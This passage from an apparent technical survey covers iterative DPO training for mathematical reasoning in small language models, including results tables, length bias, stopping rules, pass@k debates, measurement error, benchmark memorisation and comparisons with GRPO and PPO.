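| Temperature | 0.8, then 1.3 from round 3 | 0.7 | 0.7, then 1.0 from round 4 and 1.2 in round 6 |

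**Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization** shows the usual pattern of a large first gain followed by smaller ones. The figures are the percentages of test problems that Llama 2 70B solved.

| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | not run |
| MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | not run |

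The second round did more than supply extra data, since doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy only to 74.8%. The test is imperfect because the extra pairs came from the same 30 solutions to each problem, so the model saw more combinations but few new mistakes. Still, another round provides new mistakes by sampling from the improved model.

**DPO-augmented self-training** discards the trained model after every round and keeps only its solutions. After an initial round of SFT, the model generates five solutions to each problem for DPO. The DPO model then generates three more, and the correct ones join the human solutions in a new SFT dataset. SFT on this dataset starts again from the base model, as in STaR.

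DPO is mainly used here to produce better training data. In the first round, it barely changed Flan-T5-Large's pass@1, but it clearly raised pass@10 and gave the SFT step more correct solutions. After three rounds, GSM8K accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 35.6% for the same loop without DPO and 30.8% for SFT on human solutions alone. Repeated SFT therefore accounted for most of the gain, and DPO added 1.8 points, or about 24 test problems.

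A calculator filled in the arithmetic as the models wrote. Without it, accuracy was much lower in every round. Wang and colleagues suspect that small models without a calculator produce many solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps, which then enter the next dataset.

The smaller Flan-T5-Base stopped improving by the third round, while Flan-T5-Large was still improving, so the right number of rounds evidently varies between models.

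**DPO-VP** offers the best test of raising the temperature. Accuracy had almost levelled off after three rounds at 0.7, so Tu and colleagues compared staying at 0.7 with moving to 1.0 in rounds four and five and to 1.2 in rounds six and seven. The table gives average accuracy on five tests, which was 32.0% before training.

| Temperature | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
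| Fixed at 0.7 | 44.5 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 45.5 |
| Raised | 44.5 | 44.7 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 47.6 |

Raising the temperature added about two points from the fifth round on. This benefit is likely but not certain, because the averages include two small tests, AMC23 and AIME24, where one extra correct answer raises the average by 0.5 or 0.7 points. The fixed-temperature run also rose by 1.9 points in round six without any change in settings. DPO-VP is the model from round six, which has the highest average in the table. If these test scores were used to decide when to stop, its 48.2% is slightly inflated.

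*B-STaR* (2024) automates the choice of temperature and reward threshold for a related self-training method. Before each round, it tests different combinations on a small set of problems, 600 in its MATH experiments, and picks the one that best balances varied solutions with reliable selection. This seems more sensible than copying a schedule from another model, although the threshold is only meaningful with a reward model.

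### Why the gains shrink

Each round of Pang and colleagues' run removed a smaller share of the model's remaining errors on GSM8K: 39% in the first, 18% in the second, 14% in the third, and less than 3% in the fourth. The 100% limit on accuracy therefore doesn't explain the slowdown.

One cause is that fewer problems still produce both right and wrong solutions, which is why Pang and colleagues ran low on pairs for the science questions. Their steady supply on GSM8K is misleading, because a cap of about 60,000 pairs, the human solutions and the higher temperature all helped keep the count level, which can hide a drop in the number of useful problems.

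The solutions also become less varied. In Xiong and colleagues' run, the share of correct samples rose from 47% to 76% while their diversity fell quickly. In theory, the ideal DPO update preserves the balance among correct solutions to a problem, because it multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. But real training uses only the solutions the model happened to write, which may not include a rare but valid approach. Training then favours the approaches that did appear, and the next round uses the resulting model as its reference, so the rare approach becomes even less likely to appear.

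Reusing the same problems causes further trouble. Pang and colleagues suggest that their fixed set of problems limited what the model could learn. Xiong and colleagues found that a model can memorise a final answer and give it even when its reasoning is wrong. They therefore deleted "correct" solutions in which the last piece of code failed but the model gave the known answer anyway. When a model doesn't write code, there is no such obvious sign of memorisation, so these solutions would stay in the data as winners.

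Xiong and colleagues' three rounds added 3.0, 0.6 and 1.5 points on MATH, so the gains did not shrink steadily. Using different problems and some older samples in each round may have helped the third round, though a one-point difference could be chance.

A model that marks its own answers can stop improving even when it could still learn from the problems with correct labels. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* tested this with puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. Gemma 3 4B solved 31.0% of them before training and 40.7% after one round of DPO on its own judgements. The best of four settings reached 43.3% after two rounds and 44.1% after three, a difference well within the noise. When the third round used the true answers instead, accuracy rose to 52.6%.

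It also mattered which round used the true answers. In a version that moved to harder puzzles in the second round, using true answers only in that round gave 53.3%, the same as using them in both. Using them only in the first round gave 48.0% at best. Someone with few known answers should probably save them for the last round and the hardest problems.

### Why answers get longer

DPO can make answers longer because it adds up log-probabilities over every token. If the preferred answers tend to be longer than the rejected ones, the model can reduce the loss partly by writing longer answers. The next round then starts with longer samples, and the same length bias can make them longer still.

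*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on answers that a reward model had ranked. After three rounds of ordinary DPO, the model's answers were about four times as long as before training and nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. Many contained pointless repetition.

Their remedy adds a length term to the loss:

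loss = −log σ( β × gap + α × (winner's length − loser's length) )

The gap is the difference in log-probability that DPO normally widens, measured relative to the reference model. Lengths are in tokens, and α is 0.02. If the winner is 100 tokens longer, the length term adds 2, so the pair counts as partly learned and its initial weight in training drops from 0.50 to 0.12. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the initial weight rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs whose winner is the shorter answer.

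This kept the average length almost constant over three rounds, but GSM8K accuracy went from 72.0% before training to 73.7%, 66.4% and 65.8% after successive rounds. The big drop came in the second round, which was the first to use the penalty and also the first to train on the model's own answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report no GSM8K scores for the run without a penalty, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

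Evidence from reasoning tasks gives little support for a length penalty. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model, found that length-regularised DPO shortened answers without improving overall performance. Ordinary DPO did better, particularly on mathematics and coding. The same may well be true of small models, since a shorter solution can simply be one with missing steps.

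An α tuned for chat also can't be used directly for long chains of thought. If the winner is 1,000 tokens longer than the loser, an α of 0.02 adds 20 to the expression and reduces the pair's weight to practically zero. The model would then learn almost nothing from a correct solution that was longer because it included 1,000 tokens of checking.

*TELLER* (2026), which applies iterative DPO to matching table entries with a knowledge base, divides each solution's log-probability by its length. This removes the advantage of having more tokens without directly rewarding short answers. The paper treats length bias, outdated rejected solutions and the falling probability of preferred solutions as separate problems, so a new round of samples should not be expected to fix all three.

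Some growth in length is probably useful. Tu and colleagues describe their model's answers as stable in length, but in their own results the average over five tests rose from 667 to 881 tokens. Length barely changed on MATH-500, from 651 to 654 tokens, but rose from 748 to 1,251 on the much harder AIME24. Accuracy improved on both, so the model may have been doing more work on harder problems. Models trained by reinforcement learning from the same base averaged 777 to 912 tokens, so the growth was not unique to DPO.

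Long answers can still run into the length limit, which was 2,048 tokens in Tu and colleagues' tests. A solution cut off there has no final answer, so the verifier marks it wrong even if every step was right. Xiong and colleagues deleted all solutions over their limit, right or wrong, before building pairs. This keeps the model from learning to avoid long solutions just because they were cut off.

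### A stopping rule

The runs above suggest a simple rule, though its thresholds are rough judgements rather than tested values:

1. After each round, measure accuracy on the held-out problems. If it has clearly improved, continue.
2. If it hasn't, change one thing and run one more round. Raise the temperature, add new problems or mix in samples from the previous model.
3. If that round brings no clear gain either, stop and keep the best model so far.
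4. Stop at once if accuracy falls sharply, and go back to the previous model before changing any settings.

A second chance after the first flat round matters because stopping there would have ended Tu and colleagues' run after round four, at 44.7%, and missed another 3.5 points. Without a change of settings, however, whether extra rounds help is mostly luck.

A "clear" gain has to be larger than the noise. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 held-out problems switch between right and wrong from one round to the next. Chance alone then typically moves the score by about one point, so a gain of less than two points is weak evidence of improvement. Pang and colleagues' last round added 0.5 points, or about seven test problems, which would not be a clear gain. Sampling several answers to each held-out problem reduces the noise.

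The share of training problems that yield **usable pairs**, with both a right and a wrong solution, helps to decide what to change. It should be measured before adding human solutions or capping the number of pairs, and with the same temperature and number of samples each time so that rounds are comparable. If the share is falling because the model now solves most problems every time, harder problems will help more than another round on the old ones. If most problems still have only wrong solutions, Wu and colleagues' results favour SFT over more DPO.

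There is no firm minimum number of pairs. Lee and colleagues saw consistent gains with as few as 1,000 selected pairs, but those pairs were not self-generated. For self-generated data, 1,000 pairs, each from a different problem, seems a reasonable point at which to look for new data, and 20 pairs from each of 50 problems would be a poor substitute.

A sharp fall in **winner probability**, together with lower held-out accuracy, suggests that the learning rate is too high or that the loss needs the NLL term. A higher winner probability doesn't mean a better model, so it isn't a useful target. In the third round of Xiong and colleagues' runs, the winners' average log-probability was −126 with the NLL term and −166 without it, yet the model trained without it was more accurate. They suspect that the term narrowed the range of solutions the model would write.

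**Answer length** needs checking separately for right and wrong solutions, along with the share of solutions that reach the length limit. Longer solutions are no reason to stop if accuracy is rising too. If length grows while accuracy stays flat, reading some of the solutions should come before adding a length penalty. The fix for repetition is better filtering of the winning solutions, while solutions cut off in the middle of sound reasoning need a higher length limit.

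## Measuring whether reasoning has improved

A rise in pass@1 means the model's first answer is right more often. The model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. The score can also rise by chance, or because the model has learned the answer format or memorized test problems during pretraining.

Comparing pass@1 with pass@k helps separate the first two explanations. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 30% to 60%, pass@1 gains 30 points, but pass@8 only rises from 94% to almost 100%. If training raises the chance from zero to 30%, pass@1 also gains 30 points, but pass@8 gains 94. A higher pass@1 with a flat pass@8 therefore suggests that the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve, rather than able to solve new ones.

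### The self-improvement reversal

Wu and colleagues, who proposed the coverage rule for choosing between SFT and DPO, also tested what their pass@1 gains consisted of. They call it "self-improvement reversal" when pass@1 rises while broader abilities decline. All three tests used Mistral-7B, and the starting model had already been through the initial SFT.

Wu and colleagues first looked at test problems that the starting model got wrong and a later model got right when both used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. They then gave the starting model up to 64 tries at these problems, at a temperature of 0.75. With more tries, it solved nearly all of them. They conclude that training mainly helped the model select correct answers it could already produce.

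With 64 tries, however, even a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Going from that 5% to a correct first answer is a large improvement for anyone using the model. On CSQA's five-option questions, random guessing has a 97% chance of finding the right answer within 16 tries, so the test is not very informative there.

The second test measured diversity across 50 solutions to each problem, separately for right and wrong solutions. It used three measures:

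- **Distinct n-grams** counts the different word sequences in the solutions, averaged over sequences of one to five words.
- **Sentence-BERT diversity** turns each solution into a vector that represents its meaning, then subtracts the average cosine similarity between the vectors from 1.
- **Distinct equations** is the share of equations in the solutions that are unique. A model that always halves 48 and adds the two months, and never multiplies 48 by 1.5, scores lower.

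All three measures of diversity fell over the rounds, whether training used SFT, DPO or both, although DPO kept slightly more diversity of meaning than SFT. The loss of variety may be harmless among wrong answers, but it is more worrying among correct ones because the next round has fewer approaches to learn from.

For the third test, Wu and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on the algebra problems in MATH, which have five levels of difficulty. Iterative SFT and the alternating version lowered overall accuracy, while iterative DPO raised it. But DPO also widened the gap between easy and hard problems, which they measured as

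group disparity = (accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1

They interpret this as DPO improving on simple problems at the expense of complex ones, but disparity can also rise when the model improves on both. For example, if level 1 accuracy rises from 40% to 50% and level 5 accuracy from 8% to 9%, disparity goes from 0.80 to 0.82. The accuracy at each level is more informative than the ratio.

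### One answer compared with eight

Tu and colleagues report scores for one greedy answer, a majority vote among eight sampled answers, and pass@8. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B before and after one round of DPO with known answers. Minerva-Math has 272 problems, many of them in physics.

| Test | One answer | Majority of eight | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.4 → 89.8 | 92.1 → 93.5 | 97.2 → 97.3 |
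| MATH-500 | 64.2 → 74.2 | 74.6 → 78.2 | 87.8 → 87.6 |
| Chinese college entrance exam | 55.6 → 62.9 | 61.3 → 67.3 | 76.6 → 76.9 |
| Minerva-Math | 20.6 → 25.0 | 18.4 → 24.6 | 35.3 → 41.2 |

On the first three tests, pass@8 barely changed, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' conclusion. On MATH-500, the model's majority vote before DPO was as accurate as its single answer after DPO. In effect, DPO taught the model to give in one try the answers it could previously find by voting, so it now needs about an eighth of the compute to reach that accuracy.

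Minerva-Math is the exception, where pass@8 rose by 5.9 points, or 16 problems. The same training lowered pass@8 on Minerva-Math by 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.3 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B, so the gain may be partly luck.

In the three-round run with an updated reward model, the greedy score on MATH-500 rose every round, from 64.2% to 71.8%, 73.0% and 75.0%. A majority vote among 256 answers did not improve on its first-round score. It rose from 79.2% to 82.2% in the first round, fell to 80.8% in the second and ended at 81.4%. On Minerva-Math, both measures rose every round, and the vote went from 28.7% to 39.8%.

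The DPO step in Wang and colleagues' method had the opposite effect, raising Flan-T5-Large's pass@10 much more than its pass@1. Flan-T5-Large is a weak model, so its pass@10 had more room to rise. The SFT before DPO may also matter. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem and found that longer SFT made Gemma-2-2B's answers, arithmetic and wording steadily less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that DPO after SFT slightly increased diversity on a few mathematics and coding tasks, including GSM8K, and suggests that DPO can partly undo a collapse caused by SFT. However, Wu and colleagues' models had also been through SFT, and their diversity still fell.

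### Does this kind of training add abilities?

Most research on whether reasoning has improved concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a family of methods that includes GRPO and rewards answers that a verifier accepts. The results may not carry over exactly to iterative DPO, but both approaches train the model on its own answers, using the same kind of verifier.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute by comparing models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. With 128 tries per problem on Minerva-Math, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before training than after. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter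 model, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the untrained models were reaching correct answers by guessing. For GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, they read the solutions that reached the correct answer. The untrained model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The untrained model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing reasoning easier to sample but does not create new reasoning, whereas learning from a stronger model's solutions can.

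Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared which of about 3,400 questions models could solve before and after RLVR, giving them a thousand or more tries at each. After RLVR, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 questions it hadn't solved before and failed 175 it had previously solved. Two runs of the same model would also differ, because rare successes come and go by chance, but the gains and losses should be roughly equal. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also lost more questions than they gained, but by much smaller margins.

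Those losses can accompany large practical gains. On a graph-colouring task, an earlier version of ProRL raised accuracy with one try from 12% to 96%, while both the trained and untrained models reached 100% with 2,048 tries.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses fall mainly on problems the untrained model solves in less than 10% of tries but can still solve within 256. DPO seems likely to have the same weakness, because such problems seldom yield a training pair, and training on other problems can make the model stop producing the rare correct solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR has difficulty extending what a model can do because problems the model never solves provide no training signal.

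### Replies to the pass@k studies

Pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. In *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), an untrained model reached 100% on a probability task after 8,192 tries, but the task had only 30 possible answers. Uniform guessing would succeed 99% of the time within 128 tries. AIME is less vulnerable to guessing because it has 1,000 possible answers, but 1,024 uniform guesses would still include the right one 64% of the time. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends between 2 and 32 tries for this reason.

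Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, instead used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a solution as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a small model, with a version trained by RLVR. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K on AIME24 and AIME25, up to 1,024 tries. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, and there was none on Minerva-Math.

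This conflicts with Yue and colleagues' reading of individual solutions, and neither study is conclusive. Yue and colleagues had people check a small sample. Wen and colleagues covered many more solutions but relied mostly on a language model to check them, and Rao and colleagues found that such judges miss many of the errors mathematicians catch. A language model judge might also favour a trained model's solutions for their tidier style.

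Wen and colleagues also explain why checking only final answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, rewarding right answers will, on average, make sound reasoning more likely. The same should apply to DPO, since sound solutions are chosen as the preferred response more often. But the effect is slow. Late in their training run, the model got nearly all the easy training questions right, yet a substantial share of those answers still came with flawed reasoning.

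The results also depend on the task and the model. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the untrained model overtook the trained one on AIME at 7 billion parameters but not at 32 billion. On logic puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining data, RLVR let models of both sizes solve a wider range of problems.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can create new abilities by making a model more reliable at each step of a problem. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,250 tries, so 256 tries would usually all fail and the problem would look impossible. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time, even though it has learned no new step.

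There is some evidence that training can improve a small model's reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. After training with correct rewards, the model scored higher than the untrained model's best of 16 tries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not achieve this.

Studies of models' internals have not resolved the dispute either. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR makes some outputs more likely but does not change how a model internally represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that were inactive early in training and active by the end, and takes them as evidence of new reasoning behaviour. These features could also reflect behaviour that the model was capable of before RLVR but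 rarely showed.

Most of the measured gains from iterative DPO in small models are better described as greater reliability than as new capabilities. Tu and colleagues reach a similar view from reading their model's answers. The model already re-evaluated its work before training, and did so more often afterward.

### How large is the measurement error?

If a model answers n problems once each and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

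√( p(1 − p) / n )

The true score usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. The table applies the formula to scores that Tu and colleagues report. The GSM8K score is for Qwen2.5-7B after one round, and the others are for their six-round model.

| Test | Problems | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 26.7 | 8.1 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 67.5 | 7.4 |
| Minerva-Math | 272 | 35.3 | 2.9 |
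| MATH-500 | 500 | 74.8 | 1.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 89.8 | 0.8 |

The AIME24 score of 26.7% is 8 problems out of 30, and two standard errors either way give a range of about 10% to 43%. Before training, the model solved 5. Comparing the two models on the same problems removes some of the uncertainty, because both face the same easy and hard ones. But even if the trained model solved the same 5 problems and 3 more, all three differences would favour it by chance one time in eight if the models were equally good.

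An average over several tests is less precise than it might seem when a 30-problem test gets the same weight as a 500-problem test, because the least precise scores then contribute most of the error. The six-round model averaged 48.2% over five tests, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, most of it from AIME24 and AMC23.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each. Changing only the random seed moved scores by 5 to 15 points, with the largest swings on AIME24 and AMC23. Averaging ten runs made the AIME24 scores much more stable, but it does not reduce the uncertainty from having only 30 problems, because every run uses the same ones.

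Settings that papers often don't report also affected scores. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running one model on a different computing cluster changed its AIME24 score by up to 8 points. A low limit on answer length reduced accuracy by cutting off solutions. Tu and colleagues used one greedy answer per problem for their main results, which removes the randomness of sampling but not the effects of hardware or the choice of problems.

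When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under uniform conditions, many improvements shrank or disappeared. The reported gains for Open-RS, a set of 1.5-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, were 10 to 15% on several tests, but the retest found no significant gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues also looked for a loss of diversity and found no consistent fall in pass@5 or pass@10. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, whose untrained models usually needed far more than ten tries to overtake the trained ones.

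### Memorised problems and prompt formats

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing, for example when a model has memorised the test problems. MATH-500 is not the only benchmark affected. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also gave models the first 60% of each question from other benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each model reproduced the remaining text exactly. The AMC set is the 83-problem version, and LiveMathBench is a 100-problem set from May 2025.

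| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME24 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME25 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva-Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions when given them with the end cut off. Memorisation can distort pass@k as well as pass@1. If the untrained model has memorised an answer, it will probably produce it within eight tries, which leaves little room for training to improve pass@8. This may be one reason why Qwen2.5-7B's pass@8 stayed flat on MATH-500 but rose on Minerva-Math, which shows almost no sign of memorisation.

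Gains from reinforcement learning also look smaller on newer tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested LIMR and Oat-Zero, two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On AIME24, they averaged 30.7% and 28.0%, compared with 20.7% for the original model. On AIME25, they averaged 7.8% and 8.8%, compared with 8.7%. AIME25 was harder for all three models, which could hide a small gain, but a general improvement in reasoning as large as AIME24 suggested should have shown up.

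Prompt format can create an apparent gain in another way. Qwen2.5's base models score much worse when the prompt uses the official chat template, which marks where a user's message begins and ends. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B largely raised its MATH-500 score to what the base model achieved without the template. In a comparison that uses the template both before and after training, this recovery would look like better reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models already trained to follow instructions, by contrast, do worse without their template. Each model therefore needs testing with the prompt that suits it best.

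The random rewards that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score are a useful control because they contain no information about which answers are right. On the newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved the model, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports that the small gains on LiveMathBench were on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests that better-presented solutions produced those gains.

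Tu and colleagues' experiment with swapped winners and losers is a similar control for DPO, since swapping half the pairs makes the labels random. Accuracy dropped at high swap rates, which suggests that their gains depended on correct labels. Their six-round model's average score also rose from 46.0% to 51.4% on five tests less similar to its training problems. These tests covered Chinese-language mathematics, science, programming and English reading. Most of the gain came from two programming tests, and the score on an English reading test fell slightly. The model initially scored only 5.1% on one of the programming tests, so learning to present code properly may explain part of the rise.

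### A minimum set of tests

The following tests would catch most of the problems described above. The numbers are judgements based on these studies, not established standards.

1. **A fair starting score.** Test the untrained model with several prompts and keep the best result. Count answers with format errors or cut-off solutions separately from wrong answers.
2. **A large test and a new one.** Use at least 500 problems for the main comparison. Add problems published after the model's release, or generate new ones. Treat AIME and AMC as supplementary, and average at least ten runs on each.
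3. **Several answers per problem.** Sample 16 answers at the same temperature before and after training, and report pass@1, the majority vote and pass@8. If c of n answers are right, the estimate of pass@k for a problem is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 right answers out of 16, pass@8 is 77%.
4. **Problems gained and lost.** List both, and report the standard error of the difference. A total that stays the same can hide many changes in which problems the model solves.
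5. **Accuracy by difficulty.** Give the score at each level, and include at least one test from outside the training set.
6. **Sound reasoning.** Have someone read about 100 correct solutions from before training and 100 from after, without knowing which are which.
7. **A random-label control.** Train once on the same pairs with winners and losers assigned at random. Any gain that remains does not come from learning which answers are right.

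The sampling takes little compute compared with training. Sampling 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems produces 16,000 answers, whereas one of Tu and colleagues' single-round experiments needed about 60,000 just to build its pairs. Reading the solutions and training the control model take more effort, but both are needed only once, for the final model.

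## Choosing between this method and its rivals

The main alternatives to iterative DPO are repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers, online reinforcement learning, and distillation from a larger model. When both methods start from the same model, iterative DPO usually scores a few points below the best reinforcement learning runs but needs less hardware. If a strong teacher model is available, distillation tends to beat both on mathematics.

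### How the rivals work

Repeated SFT, which began with STaR, trains only on correct answers. Newer papers call it rejection sampling or RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning).

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes a batch of answers and the verifier rewards the correct ones. A second network, the critic, estimates at each token how much reward the answer will earn. Training makes a token more likely if the answer earns more than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it earns less. Clipping keeps each update small. After a few updates, the model writes new answers and the process repeats.

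GRPO removes the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of four solutions to Natalia's problem are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58.

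The table compares these methods with iterative DPO and distillation.

| Method | Learns from wrong answers | New samples | Extra models in memory during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated SFT | No | Every round | None |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | Every round | Reference model |
| PPO | Yes | Every few updates | Critic, usually a reference model |
| GRPO | Yes | Every few updates | Usually a reference model |
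| Distillation | Usually not | None | None |

PPO's critic is often as large as the model itself, and *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) gives this as a reason to use GRPO instead. Iterative DPO can even train without keeping the reference model in memory, because the pairs stay the same throughout a round and a script can compute the reference probabilities before training starts.

### DPO and GRPO make similar updates

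*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) contains a proof that DPO and GRPO build their updates from the same parts. Suppose m of K answers are right and n are wrong. Ignoring clipping and treating each answer as a whole, a GRPO step moves the parameters along

(√(mn)/K) × (average of ∇ log p over right answers − average of ∇ log p over wrong answers)

A DPO step moves the model's parameters along the same kind of gradient difference as a GRPO step, taken between one right answer and one wrong answer. The two steps differ only in how they weight this difference. GRPO's weight depends on how many of the sampled answers are right, and is largest when half of them are. DPO's weight, the σ factor, shrinks as training separates the right answer from the wrong one, whereas GRPO keeps updating the model as long as it still gives both right and wrong answers to the problem.

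*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which GRPO with two answers per problem matched GRPO with sixteen. GRPO's similarity to DPO helps explain this otherwise odd result, because when one answer is right and the other is wrong, GRPO contrasts the pair much as DPO does. Two answers work best when the model is right 30% to 70% of the time. At a success rate of 10%, both answers are wrong 81% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the problem.

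*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested 7-billion-parameter models and found that larger groups worked better when the compute budget was large, and smaller groups when it was small.

### How fresh do the samples need to be?

If the updates are so similar, the age of the samples could explain much of the difference in results. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying how many training updates passed before the model that writes the answers received the latest weights. The table gives accuracy averaged over 50 answers per problem. NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, also supplied the training data.

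| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing the samples clearly helped, but doing it every 100 updates worked as well as doing it after every update. DPO also matched GRPO. The differences among the last four rows are mostly within measurement error.

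Some versions of iterative DPO refresh their samples about this often. Based on the settings that Rao and colleagues report, one of their rounds on Llama lasted about 80 updates with two samples per problem and about 250 with sixteen. In Xiong, Shi and colleagues' 2024 work on models that write code, a round could last 600 updates. The number of pairs per update also varies between studies, so the comparison is rough. Stale samples probably do little harm in short rounds, but nobody has tested longer rounds in this way.

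### Sensitivity to settings

DPO has a reputation for being easy to run, and it tolerates some changes to its training settings. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average mathematics score stayed between 26.1% and 27.5% as the weight of the KL penalty varied from 0.01 to 1.

DPO training can still diverge without warning, as Lanchantin and colleagues often saw. Raising epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimizer that damps updates when gradients are tiny, made this less common. When they kept the reference model fixed during online DPO, answers could become very short, and accuracy fell when they did. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) term made no difference, probably because the probabilities of the preferred answers barely dropped in their runs.

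Reinforcement learning can also be difficult on small models. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, found GRPO unstable on a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Right answers to the same problem ranged from about 12,000 to 20,000 tokens, and on hard problems the model could need 128 attempts to get one right answer. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the model's majority-vote score on AIME24 fell steadily. The researchers got a stable run by choosing problems with answers of similar length, balancing right and wrong answers, and lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 during training.

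### Comparisons on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

More groups have tried these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B than on any other small model. Tu and colleagues compared their six-round model, DPO-VP, with several published models trained from the same base by reinforcement learning. The five tests are MATH-500, Minerva-Math, OlympiadBench, AMC23 and AIME24. The last column leaves out AMC23 and AIME24, which have only 70 problems combined.

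| Model | Training | Five tests | Three larger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 32.0 | 35.3 |
| DPO-VP | Iterative DPO | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| GRPO-Zero | GRPO | 43.7 | 49.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | PPO | 46.9 | 49.2 |
| PURE-VR | Reinforcement learning | 47.7 | 52.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 53.0 |

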